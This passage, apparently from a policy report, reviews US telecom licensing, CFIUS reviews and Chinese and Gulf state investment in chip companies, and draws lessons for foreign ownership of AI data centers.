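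3Leaf is the telecom-era case closest to AI compute, because training a large model also depends on making many machines work as one. The case shows that a low price does not protect a deal, since CFIUS unwound the purchase even though it was only $2 million. The purchase covered patents and know-how, which are very hard to get back once copied.

### Team Telecom and the FCC

CFIUS reviews transactions, but a foreign-owned carrier can also enter the United States without buying a company, by applying to the FCC for a licence. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier needs FCC authority to offer service, and the FCC must decide whether granting it serves the public interest. Landing a submarine cable also requires a licence. Since the 1990s, the FCC has asked the security agencies for advice when an applicant has significant foreign ownership. The agencies review these applications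 through a group known as Team Telecom.

For most of that time Team Telecom had no formal status and no deadlines. Executive Order 13913 established it as a committee in April 2020, with the Attorney General as chair and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security as members. It has 120 days for an initial review and 90 more for a second one if needed. It can recommend that the FCC grant a licence, refuse it or grant it on condition that the applicant complies with a security agreement. It can also review existing licences.

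Team Telecom cannot revoke anything. The FCC defers to the agencies' expertise on security, but its commissioners make the decision by vote and publish their reasons, and a court can overturn it. China Unicom, a Chinese state carrier, argued that the statute lets the FCC issue these certificates but not revoke them. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the power to issue them implies the power to revoke them. By contrast, the law shields a presidential order against a merger from that kind of challenge.

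For an owner, the more important difference is how long an approval lasts. A CFIUS clearance brings a safe harbor, but the FCC can withdraw a telecom licence because the public interest has changed, even if the carrier has done nothing new.

### China Mobile and China Telecom

China Mobile, the world's largest mobile carrier by subscribers, applied for section 214 authority in 2011. The agencies recommended refusal seven years later, and the FCC refused the application in May 2019. China Mobile was a new applicant with no record of broken promises in the United States. The objection was to its ownership by the Chinese state and what that state could make it do.

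China Telecom's American subsidiary had held its FCC authority since the early 2000s, and in 2007 it signed a letter of assurances to the Justice Department, the FBI and Homeland Security. Baker received the letter for Homeland Security, which had negotiated DP World's letter the year before. In April 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC revoke the authority. Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations* describes the agencies' 14-factor test, which they had first applied publicly to China Mobile. Thirteen factors counted against China Telecom, and the other, its lack of a criminal history, was neutral.

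The FCC agreed in October 2021 and gave China Telecom's American subsidiary sixty days to stop its licensed services. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) rests on several independent grounds. One is that the Chinese government controls the subsidiary and would very probably force it to comply with demands that no independent court could review. Another is that relations with China had changed since the FCC first let the company in. The FCC concluded that China Telecom could store, disrupt or misroute American communications for espionage. Misrouting was a familiar complaint. Networks tell each other which paths to use through a system that does little to check what they announce, and Lawfare wrote that Chinese carriers had repeatedly exploited its flaws to pull traffic through China.

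The remaining grounds, which concerned the company's conduct, most clearly explain why officials thought new conditions would fail. In the 2007 letter, China Telecom had promised to take "all practicable measures" to keep outsiders away from American customers' records. The agencies asked for its cybersecurity policies in June 2018, but the company did not supply them until December. It said that it had followed various written policies all along, but it never gave the FCC copies or evidence of when it had adopted them. In March 2019 the agencies asked for logs showing when affiliates outside the United States had looked at American records, and the FCC also counted the company's failure to provide them against it. China Telecom replied that it could not have broken the letter because the letter did not specify any particular policy or standard.

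That reply had some merit. The letter contained only five commitments, and none required an outside auditor, security-cleared American managers or staff screening. The United States never applied the Global Crossing conditions to China Telecom, so the company's record cannot show that they would have failed.

The FCC's answer was about trust, because every such agreement relies on the company to report honestly on events that inspectors will not see. The FCC found that China Telecom had shown a "lack of candor, trustworthiness, and reliability". An auditor can establish where the servers are and who holds the passwords, but is much less likely to catch a routing change that lasts twenty minutes. If the owner's government can order the company to make that change and keep it secret, better clauses help only a little. I find this convincing for a company that runs the network itself, but less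 so for an owner barred from operations by the terms.

Read literally, the FCC's finding about compulsion could cover state companies from many countries where courts cannot overrule the government, including Gulf monarchies. But the FCC paired it with a finding specific to China, that the security environment had changed, and it has not applied the reasoning to Gulf carriers. Gulf investors would still have reason to worry, because relations between governments can change during the life of a data center.

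Exclusion has been narrower than the word suggests. The FCC later revoked the authority of China Unicom and of two affiliated carriers, Pacific Networks and ComNet, and the courts upheld every revocation. But the orders applied only to services that need this authority, and did not cover the carriers' affiliates. Carr complained in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that many excluded companies were still operating in the United States or could be. The FCC proposed closing part of this gap in *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026). In November 2026 it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026).

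### How conditions fail

In August 2024 CFIUS announced that T-Mobile would pay $60 million for breaking its 2018 agreement. It was the largest penalty CFIUS had disclosed and the first for which it named the company. According to CFIUS, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021 and did not report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's efforts to limit any harm.

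T-Mobile blamed the violations on technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's and affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests (Insurance Journal, 2024). Sweeting, in *T-Mobile fined $60M over data security violations*, adds that the data went to the wrong law enforcement agency and never left the law enforcement community. CFIUS nonetheless concluded that the violations had harmed national security. It has not described the harm, so outsiders cannot tell how serious it was.

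Nothing public suggests that Deutsche Telekom or the German government sought or received the data. The conditions failed because of an ordinary software problem during a merger, and the data involved was of the kind that the Global Crossing contract had protected most closely. The late reporting was arguably the worse breach, because monitors rely on companies to tell them when something goes wrong, and they lost time because T-Mobile reported late. The penalty came three years after the last incident and was less than a day's revenue for T-Mobile, which took in more than $78 billion in 2023.

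Other owners have undermined their agreements more directly. In a case that CFIUS resolved in 2024 with an $8.5 million penalty, a company's majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors. This left the post of security director vacant and the board's security committee defunct, so nobody provided the oversight that the agreement required. The Global Crossing contract was meant to prevent such a vacancy by delaying removals until a successor was in place. In another case, the parties never moved sensitive assets into the protected subsidiary meant to hold them. The foreign buyer had to give up its interest in that subsidiary, and the parties agreed to an $18 million penalty.

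Besides imposing fines, CFIUS can in some circumstances revoke the safe harbor and review the deal again, or go to court for an injunction. It can also require a company to file its future deals for up to five years. All of these remedies come after the breach, and that may be tolerable when a file is misdirected but is much less so when the loss is permanent.

### From a network to a data center

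Several of the 2003 clauses would work in an AI data center with little change, including those on cleared American security managers, staff screening, escorted visits, surprise inspections and the duty to report requests from foreign governments. Equipment approval would have to cover chips, the software that manages them, and the controllers for power and cooling as well as routers, since all of these could carry a back door.

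The rule that only people in the United States may control the network would become a rule about who can log in to the servers, and from where. Newer telecom agreements already come close to this. A 2020 letter of agreement from the cable operator GCX defines access as the physical or logical ability to read, divert or otherwise obtain non-public information from a system, a definition that would cover a technician copying model weights.

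Keeping records in the country would help less with a data center. Phone records lose value with age, so a spy needs a steady supply of them, but a thief needs to steal a model's weights only once. A data center agreement would need to limit how much data can leave the building and require encryption keys that the owner does not hold. The telecom contract had no clause quite like that.

Global Crossing also ran its own network, so one contract covered nearly everything. In a data center, the owner of the building, the operator of the machines and the laboratory training the model may be three different companies. If a sovereign fund owns only the building and its tenant controls the machines, the agreement could be shorter, covering physical entry and the owner's power to cut off electricity or end the lease. If the fund's company operates the machines, the agreement would need most of the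 Global Crossing terms and others besides. In either case the laboratory might also have to sign, because it would control much of the security.

The lawful access conditions would mostly not carry over to AI training clusters. The agencies wanted them so they could intercept calls, and training clusters carry few conversations worth intercepting. The agencies can already serve legal orders on cloud companies for data that customers store.

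The agencies would also lose an important source of leverage, the threat of revoking a licence, because a data center does not need section 214 authority merely to rent out computing. Capacity's *FCC eyes curbs on Chinese operators' data centres and interconnection rights* (2026) reported that the FCC was considering restrictions on data centers run by Chinese carriers. But the FCC's proposed licensing change would cover only traditional telecom services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026). For most state-owned data centers in the United States, the agencies would have to rely on the CFIUS agreement. They could include a duty to renegotiate when circumstances change, as they did in 2003, but a change in circumstances alone would no longer let CFIUS reopen the deal.

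The telecom contracts also contain no terms about who the customers are. A carrier serves nearly everyone, and the agencies did not ask Global Crossing to vet its callers. With frontier compute, the customer may be the main concern. A state that owns a data center could reserve part of it for its own models, or rent it to a company that could not buy the chips directly. An agreement for such a site would need rules on who may use the machines and for what, and the telecom cases provide no model for them.

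## Sovereign fund principles and Abu Dhabi's chip plants, 2008 to 2015

The telecom agreements each bound one owner to detailed duties. In 2008 governments tried a looser method with sovereign wealth funds, a voluntary code for all of them. The funds had bought stakes in weakened American banks that needed the capital, but Emirates 24/7's *Singapore backs joint principles for wealth funds* (2008) describes a fear in the West that foreign governments were investing for political reasons and might one day use the stakes to advance their national interests. The funds were also growing fast. In an October 2008 Treasury speech, *Deputy Secretary Robert M. Kimmitt Remarks on Policy Principles*, Kimmitt put their assets at $2 trillion to $3 trillion and thought they could reach $7 trillion to $11 trillion within five years.

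### A voluntary code

In March 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson met officials from Abu Dhabi and Singapore in Washington, along with executives of Abu Dhabi's ADIA and Singapore's GIC, two large sovereign funds. They agreed on five principles for funds and four for countries receiving the investment. Singapore's Ministry of Finance published these in its *Joint Release of Policy Principles for Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2008). A fund should invest "solely on commercial grounds", not to advance its government's geopolitical goals, and should write this into its investment policy. It should disclose more about its aims and finances, keep strong internal controls, compete fairly with private firms and obey local rules. The host country should avoid protectionist barriers, publish clear rules, treat similar investors alike and keep any security restriction in proportion to a genuine risk.

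In *The US, Abu Dhabi and Singapore Get in a Room…*, written at the time for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ziemba thought the Treasury probably wanted such a deal to head off protectionist measures in Congress while still attracting investment.

The International Monetary Fund then helped 23 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, draft a fuller code. They agreed on it in Santiago, Chile, and released it in October 2008. Under the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' 24 *Santiago Principles*, a fund should publish its legal basis, its purpose and the source of its money. The government sets the objectives and appoints the governing body, but managers should choose investments independently. The fund should have its accounts audited every year and disclose its general approach to voting its shares. It should not use privileged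 government information to compete with private firms.

On motives, the Santiago text is looser than what Paulson had agreed in March. A fund should aim for the best financial return for the risk it takes, but if other considerations influence its decisions, it need only say so publicly. (The commentary on another principle still rules out any geopolitical agenda.)

The code is voluntary, and nobody can punish a fund for ignoring it. Members of the working group declared only that they had implemented the principles or intended to. Each principle is also subject to the law of the fund's home country, which is the bigger weakness for a security reviewer because a government could still force its fund to act against the code. The FCC later excluded China Telecom largely because Beijing could force the company to act regardless of its promises.

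The principles did become relevant to CFIUS reviews. In December 2008 the Treasury published guidance on what CFIUS considers when a foreign government controls the buyer, including whether the buyer's policies require commercial decisions, how independent its managers are in practice, and how much it discloses. A fund could therefore cite a good record on these points as evidence in its favor, though this did not guarantee clearance.

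ADIA, the Abu Dhabi fund that took part in drawing up the Santiago Principles, mostly holds financial investments around the world. Abu Dhabi bought into chips through two other state companies, Mubadala and the Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC). Mubadala did not commit to following the Santiago Principles until November 2020, according to IFSWF's *Mubadala Investment Company joins the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2020). Both of its main American chip deals had been completed long before then.

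### AMD gives up its factories

AMD, an American processor company and Intel's main competitor, was losing money in 2008 and could not easily pay for the next generation of factories. In October it agreed to move its manufacturing into a joint venture with ATIC, which the Abu Dhabi government wholly owned. The venture, named GlobalFoundries in March 2009, was to be a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

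According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2009), a filing with the US securities regulator, ATIC put $1.4 billion into the venture at the closing on March 2 and paid AMD $700 million for some of AMD's shares in it. ATIC also committed another $3.6 billion to $6 billion over the next five years. About $1 billion of the $1.4 billion was in notes that ATIC could convert into shares. If ATIC converted them all, it would own about 66 percent of the venture and AMD about 34 percent.

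At first, AMD and Abu Dhabi's ATIC each named four of the eight directors, although they had not invested equally. Unanimous board approval was required for the annual business plan, a sale of the company, large unplanned spending, and borrowing above a set level. But the contract also gave Abu Dhabi a way to gain control. If AMD chose not to buy its portion of new shares, ATIC had to buy them, within the limits of its commitment. A shareholder with more than 75 percent could break certain board deadlocks, and one with more than 90 percent could break others. Because AMD was short of cash, a reader of these terms in early 2009 could have guessed that Abu Dhabi would end up in control. AMD gave up its last shares in 2012.

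Mubadala also increased its existing stake in AMD, paying $124.7 million through an affiliate for 58 million shares and warrants to buy 35 million more at one cent each. It gained the right to name an AMD director for as long as it held at least 10 percent. Abu Dhabi then had an interest in both parties to a long supply contract, under which AMD promised to buy nearly all its microprocessors from GlobalFoundries until 2024 at the latest. A government that owns shares in both an AI laboratory and the data center the laboratory rents is in much the same position.

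AMD's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) Clears Path* (2009), released on January 6, reported that the Committee had cleared the joint venture and decided that Mubadala's extra investment in AMD was not a covered transaction. AMD gave no reasons and mentioned no conditions. At the time, CFIUS could review only deals that could give a foreign person control, and it presumably concluded that one director and a minority stake did not. Under the 2018 rules, a board seat can make a minority stake like this one subject to CFIUS review even without control.

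The location of AMD's plants and the plan for a new one may have made the case easier. The working plants were in Dresden, Germany, and the American part of the venture was mainly staff, patents, equipment and land, along with the proposal for a large plant in New York State. Mubadala could exercise its warrants once construction began there or in March 2011, whichever came first. Abu Dhabi was offering American politicians a factory and jobs, whereas Dubai Ports World had offered only a change of owner at existing terminals.

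The venture also created a dependence like the one that had troubled officials in the Fairchild case, where Cray would have relied on a foreign rival for an essential chip. AMD now relied on a foundry that a foreign government largely financed. But GlobalFoundries did not compete with AMD, and that government wanted AMD to do well.

### IBM pays to leave the business

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its money-losing chip-making unit. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper near one of the plants, reported in *Feds Clear GlobalFoundries to Acquire IBM Chip Unit* (2015) that the deal needed CFIUS clearance because Abu Dhabi owned GlobalFoundries.

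This unit was much more sensitive than AMD's factories. Since 2004 the Defense Department had relied on IBM for its Trusted Foundry Program, which gave US agencies access to advanced chips from a vetted supplier. The program was meant to keep designs secret and avoid chips that a foreign power might have tampered with. The supplier was now about to pass to a foreign government, although the department had started the program partly to address the risk of foreign sources, according to GAO testimony in 2015.

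The Pentagon could object to GlobalFoundries as the buyer of IBM's chip business, but it could not make IBM keep running factories at a loss. The department needed small numbers of unusual chips, some in technologies with no commercial buyers, and GAO found that the Pentagon's orders had very little influence on the market.

GlobalFoundries (2015) announced on June 29, 2015 that CFIUS had cleared the purchase, more than eight months after the companies made the deal public. That is a long time for a simple case, though a late filing could explain the delay. The deal closed two days later and brought GlobalFoundries more than 16,000 patents and applications. The company named no security conditions when it announced the clearance or the closing.

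Some security protections very probably existed, because a foreign-owned company that does classified work normally has to accept an arrangement like those Thomson-CSF and the Pentagon disagreed over in 1992. But the 2015 announcements do not show which terms, if any, Abu Dhabi accepted, so the case is a less useful precedent than Global Crossing, whose contract is public.

GlobalFoundries' plants in New York and Vermont have Trusted Foundry accreditation, according to Capital Region Chamber's *GlobalFoundries and U.S. Department of Commerce Announce Award Agreement*. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a ten-year contract with the company, worth up to $3.1 billion, for chips used in aerospace systems and weapons, Munoz reported in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*. Officials with access to the security arrangements were therefore willing to buy from the company eight years after the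 sale.

Thomson-CSF, another state-owned buyer from a friendly country, had failed to buy LTV's missile division, which earned nearly all its revenue from the US military and also had an American bidder. The IBM chip unit that GlobalFoundries succeeded in buying was mostly a commercial business, and IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take it.

### From sole owner to partner of the US government

GlobalFoundries listed its shares on Nasdaq in October 2021, and Mubadala, which had absorbed ATIC, has been selling shares since. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on GlobalFoundries’ US$950 Million Secondary Offering of Ordinary Shares* (2024) records a $950 million sale in May 2024, including $200 million that the company bought back. Mubadala still held 80.94 percent of the company in February 2026. GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) put Mubadala's stake at about 77 percent after another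 sale in March. In May, Mubadala raised about $1.8 billion more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026). At the March price, that sale would have left it with roughly 70 percent.

The US government began subsidizing the company while Mubadala still owned about four-fifths of it. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded it up to $1.5 billion under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that pays companies to make chips in the United States. NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the program, said the money would support about $13 billion of investment by the company in New York and Vermont over more than ten years. New York State promised over $550 million more.

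The US government has since become a shareholder too. In July 2026, GlobalFoundries signed a letter of intent for a $300 million research award, and under a separate agreement the Commerce Department was to receive about 1 percent of its equity (GlobalFoundries, 2026). In October, Japan agreed to put up to $21 billion into two new plants that GlobalFoundries will operate at the New York site. *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026) reported that a related agreement would raise the US government's stake from 3 percent to 7 percent, and that the government and Japanese interests would jointly own the new plants. A company spokesman told the Associated Press that, because of the Japanese money, the earlier federal funding will go to other chip investments (*GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York*, 2026).

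### How much the case proves for AI

Administrations of both parties have accepted Abu Dhabi as the main owner of an American chip manufacturer. CFIUS cleared the purchases under Bush and Obama, the government awarded the subsidy under Biden, and it took shares in the company in Trump's second term. During that time the company also made chips for US weapons. Being owned by a Gulf government therefore does not in itself bar an investor from taking even a controlling stake in a sensitive business. How far this precedent applies to a Gulf fund investing in AI depends on how many of the circumstances that helped Abu Dhabi are present.

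Abu Dhabi twice invested in chip plants when few others would. It agreed to the AMD deal in the middle of a financial crisis, and IBM had to pay its buyer to take its plants. The legal test for blocking a deal does not weigh economic benefits against security risks, but losing a supplier is itself a security risk, so a reviewer could reasonably prefer a foreign owner to a closed factory. By contrast, private investors also want to finance leading AI companies, so refusing a sovereign fund's investment would seldom shut anything down. The argument for accepting foreign money is stronger for the largest data center projects, which may need more than private lenders will provide.

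The age of GlobalFoundries' technology explains the government's tolerance only in the later years. When CFIUS cleared the AMD deal, the partners were promising a leading-edge manufacturer, and in 2015 IBM's plants were the Pentagon's source of advanced chips. CFIUS cleared both deals without knowing that GlobalFoundries would stop developing the most advanced generation of chips in 2018 and leave them to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with GlobalFoundries* describes the company's output as "legacy" chips.

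GlobalFoundries is also moving closer to frontier compute again. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement* that the company will supply TSMC with silicon interposers, with large-scale production expected in 2028. An interposer is a thin layer that connects several chips inside one package, and advanced AI processors rely on such connections. The July research award concerns silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between machines in an AI data center.

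The biggest change since these reviews is concern about China. In 2009 and 2015 few people in Washington worried that advanced chip technology would reach China through the Emirates, and nothing public suggests that this worry played a part in either review. If the same owner proposed the same deal today, it would face questions about its country's business with Chinese technology companies, and its good record at GlobalFoundries would resolve only some of them. That record still matters, because US agencies have had more than fifteen years to see how Abu Dhabi behaves as an owner. But it is stronger evidence about Mubadala than about newer funds such as MGX, the AI investor that Mubadala helped to found.

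A chip factory is also safer to share with a foreign government than a data center full of model weights. Using a chip maker's stolen secrets takes years, thousands of trained people, and machines that few companies sell and governments can stop at the border. The factory itself stays in New York, under US law. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run them, and a foreign owner building data centers at home may already have it.

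## Chinese state-backed bids for chip companies, 2015 to 2021

While CFIUS was reviewing Abu Dhabi's purchase of IBM's chip plants in 2015, Chinese state-backed investors were also bidding for chip companies. In March, an investor group led by GO Scale Capital agreed to buy most of Lumileds, the LED and car lamp business of the Dutch company Philips. In July, Tsinghua Unigroup, mostly owned by a Chinese state university, informally offered about $23 billion for Micron, the last big American maker of memory chips. Micron's managers doubted that CFIUS would allow a sale, and no deal followed.

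Many more bids followed, and they led presidents to use their blocking power more often. Presidents had blocked two deals between 1988 and late 2016, one by CATIC and one by Ralls. They then blocked three in little more than fifteen months, all involving chip companies.

### Where the money came from

China imports most of its advanced chips. In June 2014 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to build a domestic industry, and that September the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund. Its shareholders included the finance ministry, an arm of the state development bank and the state tobacco monopoly. The first round raised about 139 billion yuan, then roughly $22 billion, and cities and provinces started their own chip funds. White & Case's *President Trump Blocks Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor by Canyon Bridge*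 puts China's total reported commitment to the industry at $150 billion.

These funds made it harder to tell who was buying. The New York Times' *Rush of Chinese Investment in Europe's High-Tech Firms Is Raising Eyebrows* (2016) reports that Beijing had given chip money to a few well-known state companies but then began passing it through national and local funds to smaller firms. One fund might own part of a bidder, lend to it and also hold shares in its business partners. An ownership chart was enough to trace Thomson-CSF or DP World to a government, but a bidder financed by the chip funds could truthfully call itself private.

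At first, CFIUS cleared several such purchases. In October 2015 it approved the $1.9 billion sale of OmniVision, a California maker of image sensors, to a group that included the manager of a Beijing chip fund. A few months later it let a fund backed by the Beijing city government buy Mattson, which makes chipmaking equipment, for about $300 million.

In early 2016, Fairchild Semiconductor turned down $21.70 a share from two Chinese state-backed buyers because it thought CFIUS might refuse the deal. It accepted $20 a share from an American company instead. Fairchild's earlier plan to sell itself to Fujitsu had led Congress to create the blocking power.

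The six bids below all failed, so they say nothing about how often Chinese buyers succeeded.

| Target | Buyer | Source of money | Price | Outcome | Risk stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumileds | GO Scale Capital | Venture investors and a state company from the city of Nanchang | 80.1 percent, at a valuation of $3.3 billion | Philips ended the sale, January 2016 | None in public |
| Western Digital | Unisplendour | Companies under Tsinghua University | $3.8 billion for 15 percent | Buyer withdrew, February 2016 | None in public |
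| Aixtron | Grand Chip Investment | A Chinese businessman, a Xiamen fund and a Big Fund subsidiary | €670 million | Obama barred the purchase of the US business, December 2016 | Military uses of Aixtron's know-how |
| Lattice | Canyon Bridge | China Reform Holdings, a central state company | $1.3 billion | Trump prohibited the deal, September 2017 | Technology transfer, Chinese state support, supply chain integrity, US government use |
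| Xcerra | Hubei Xinyan | The Big Fund among its backers | $580 million | Companies gave up, February 2018 | None in public |
| Magnachip | Wise Road Capital | A Beijing private equity firm; any state share not public | $1.4 billion | Companies gave up, December 2021 | Unspecified "risks to national security" |

CFIUS objected to the Lumileds sale on security grounds, according to LEDs Magazine's *Obama set to block sale of German LED equipment maker to China* (2016). Neither side described the risk. The trade publication Silicon Semiconductor reported a common guess that the concern was gallium nitride, which Lumileds used in LEDs and defense companies use in radar. Philips later sold the same stake to Apollo, an American investment firm, at a lower valuation of about $2 billion. By contrast, Xcerra, a Massachusetts maker of chip-testing machines, got a higher offer three months after losing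 its Chinese buyer, when the American company Cohu agreed to pay about $796 million for it.

Unisplendour offered to invest in Western Digital, a disk-drive maker that was about to buy the memory-chip maker SanDisk. The offer was worth $3.8 billion, according to the AFP report *US moves to block Chinese purchase of German tech firm Aixtron* (2016). Unisplendour would have received 15 percent of the shares and one board seat, but it withdrew once CFIUS decided to investigate. Mubadala's stake in AMD had also come with a board seat, yet CFIUS had declined to review it. CFIUS explained neither decision, but the two deals seem similar enough to suggest that the investor's identity affected how closely CFIUS examined a minority stake.

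Magnachip was a Delaware company with shares listed in New York, but it had hardly any other presence in the United States. Its factories and nearly all its engineers were in South Korea. The parties did not file with CFIUS, which called in the deal for review as a non-notified transaction and ordered them not to close. In August 2021, CFIUS told them it had found no terms that would resolve the national security risks.

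### Aixtron: a German company and an American order

Aixtron makes machines that grow crystals for chips and LEDs by depositing chemicals in layers a few atoms thick. In 2015 San'an Optoelectronics, a Chinese customer, canceled a large order at the last minute and Aixtron's shares collapsed. In May 2016 Aixtron agreed to a takeover at €6 a share by Grand Chip Investment, a German company that the Chinese fund Fujian Grand Chip had created for the purpose.

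The New York Times found financial ties between San'an, the customer that canceled the order, and Fujian Grand Chip, the buyer. San'an and Xiamen Bohao, which held 49 percent of Fujian Grand Chip, had owed each other large sums. The Big Fund owned part of San'an and was lending money for the takeover through a subsidiary. These ties did not prove that anyone had arranged the cancellation to make Aixtron cheaper, and Aixtron said San'an had canceled because the machines had not met its requirements.

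Reports disagreed about who controlled Bohao, which owned 49 percent of Fujian Grand Chip. The New York Times described Bohao as a local government fund, while Semiconductor Today's *Obama bars Fujian Grand Chip's takeover of Aixtron's US business* (2016) reported that two private investors indirectly controlled it. A businessman, Liu Zhendong, owned the other 51 percent of Fujian Grand Chip. The Treasury avoided the dispute by citing the lender, Sino IC Leasing, which belonged to the Big Fund.

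Germany's economics ministry cleared the takeover of Aixtron on September 8, 2016, but withdrew the clearance on October 21, the day the main period for shareholders to accept the offer ended. According to Grand Chip Investment (2016), the ministry wrote that it had information that Aixtron's know-how included security-related technology, particularly for defense. Fortune (2016), citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that American intelligence services had warned Berlin that China could put the technology to military use. The ministry reopened its review, but the US government made its own decision on the takeover before the ministry did.

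CFIUS had jurisdiction because Aixtron owned a subsidiary in California. Aixtron had 136 of its 713 employees in the United States and made a little over a fifth of its sales there. President Obama's order of December 2, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE* (2016), barred the purchasers from acquiring the "U.S. business," which it defined as the subsidiary, its shares, and any asset that the German parent used in the subsidiary's American trade, including US patents and patent applications. This was the first time a President had blocked a deal before it closed, according to Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016).

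The order did not prohibit the purchase of the German shares, as AIXTRON (2016) pointed out the next day. In theory the buyer could have proceeded without the American business, much as DP World kept the rest of P&O. But it had made its offer conditional on clearance by CFIUS or the President, so the whole takeover lapsed when that condition was not met, Semiconductor Today (2016) reported.

The Treasury looked beyond the California subsidiary and said the risk lay in the military applications of Aixtron's "overall technical body of knowledge and experience" and in the US business's contribution to it. Most of that knowledge was in Germany, where CFIUS had no authority. The President could block only the purchase of the US business, but under the terms of the offer, that ended the whole bid.

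That wording may also help explain why the Treasury thought no mitigation would work. In the Global Crossing case, the agencies could put cleared Americans in charge of a network and keep the owner away from it. But Aixtron's buyer wanted the engineers' knowledge, which it would have obtained from the German parent regardless of any restrictions in California.

### Lattice: following the money through a private fund

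Lattice Semiconductor of Portland, Oregon makes field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Canyon Bridge, a new private equity firm in Palo Alto, California, with well-known American executives among its founders, tried to buy it. Much of the public information about the firm's origins comes from the insider trading trial of one founder, Benjamin Chow. *Insider Trading Conviction Affirmed for Corporate Outsider*, on the Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog, summarizes the trial.

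Chow first approached Lattice in April 2016 as a managing director of China Reform, an investment company owned by the Chinese government. China Reform made three offers over the summer, and Lattice's board rejected the last one in August. The next day Chow told Lattice he was leaving to start a fund, Canyon Bridge, which would make its own bid. Lattice's chief executive at first believed the fund would use private money and be based in the United States, but he soon learned that most of the money would come from China Reform. Lattice still signed a $1.3 billion deal with Canyon Bridge, announced on November 3.

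Within weeks, Reuters used public documents to trace Canyon Bridge's money to the Chinese state. Its report, carried by Fortune as *Chinese Government Money Helped Canyon Bridge Acquire U.S. Chip Maker* (2016), cited a Lattice filing with the US securities regulator that named a unit of China Venture Capital Fund as Canyon Bridge's only investor. The fund's parent was China Reform Holdings, whose sole shareholder was the State Council, according to the Chinese company register. China Reform also held a stake in the investment arm of the group that builds China's rockets and strategic missiles. James Lewis, a researcher at CSIS, called the state link "a red flag" but did not think it would necessarily stop the deal.

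President Trump's order of September 13, 2017 followed nearly the same path. In the White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017), he named as purchasers two Delaware companies, a Cayman Islands company, the Canyon Bridge fund itself, its Hong Kong limited partner Yitai Capital, and Yitai's parent, China Venture Capital Fund. Zadro, Tebbitt and Burke (2025), in *How China's State Council Acquired British Semiconductor IP*, put percentages on the chain. Yitai supplied 99 percent of the fund's money, and China Venture Capital Fund owned all of Yitai. But China Reform held only about 35 percent of China Venture Capital Fund, as its largest shareholder. (The three work for Datenna, which sells this kind of ownership research.)

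Those figures show that no single state company held more than half of China Venture Capital Fund, so a reviewer applying a simple majority test would have traced state ownership no further. The White House instead considered the shareholders together and described them all as Chinese state entities.

CFIUS usually tolerates passive limited partners, but that approach did not fit Canyon Bridge, which had only one limited partner and a manager who had come straight from that investor's parent group. Trump also prohibited any substantially equivalent deal by the purchasers' shareholders or ultimate owners, so China Reform could not finance a new fund and bid again.

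The White House gave four grounds in its *Statement from the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision*:

- the buyer might obtain Lattice's intellectual property
- the Chinese government had a role in supporting the deal
- the US government depends on the integrity of the chip supply chain
- the US government used Lattice products

The last ground seems to conflict with the Reuters report, which said that Lattice did not sell chips to the US military. Both may be true, since agencies buy routers, computers and other equipment that contains commercial chips. Lattice's two largest rivals also made the same type of chip for military use, so Lattice's designs could have helped a Chinese company enter that market.

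The companies went through three rounds of review, according to White & Case, and offered security measures, but Lattice Semiconductor (2017) said that the two sides, the companies and CFIUS, could not agree on terms. Lattice had also promised to double its American workforce from 350 to 700, but Simpson Thacher (2017) thought this had failed to outweigh the security concerns.

Nine days after the order, Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British chip designer. Imagination sold its American processor business separately, which removed the obvious basis for a CFIUS review. Britain allowed the purchase. Five years later, it ordered the Chinese-owned chip maker Nexperia to sell most of a factory in Wales.

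Incorporating in the United States did not help later buyers either. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* classed HieFo, a Delaware company ordered to give up Emcore's chip business, as a foreign person. Trump had already ordered a Hong Kong company to sell Jupiter Systems more than five years after the purchase, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Uses CFIUS to Unwind 2020 Chinese Acquisition of Jupiter Systems* (2025).

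### Broadcom and the research budget

In 2018 Broadcom, a chip company with no Chinese state owner, was trying to take over Qualcomm, the American leader in wireless chips, for $117 billion against the wishes of Qualcomm's board. Broadcom was legally based in Singapore, did much of its business in California, and was planning to move its legal home to the United States. It asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect six of its candidates as directors, which would have given it a majority of the board.

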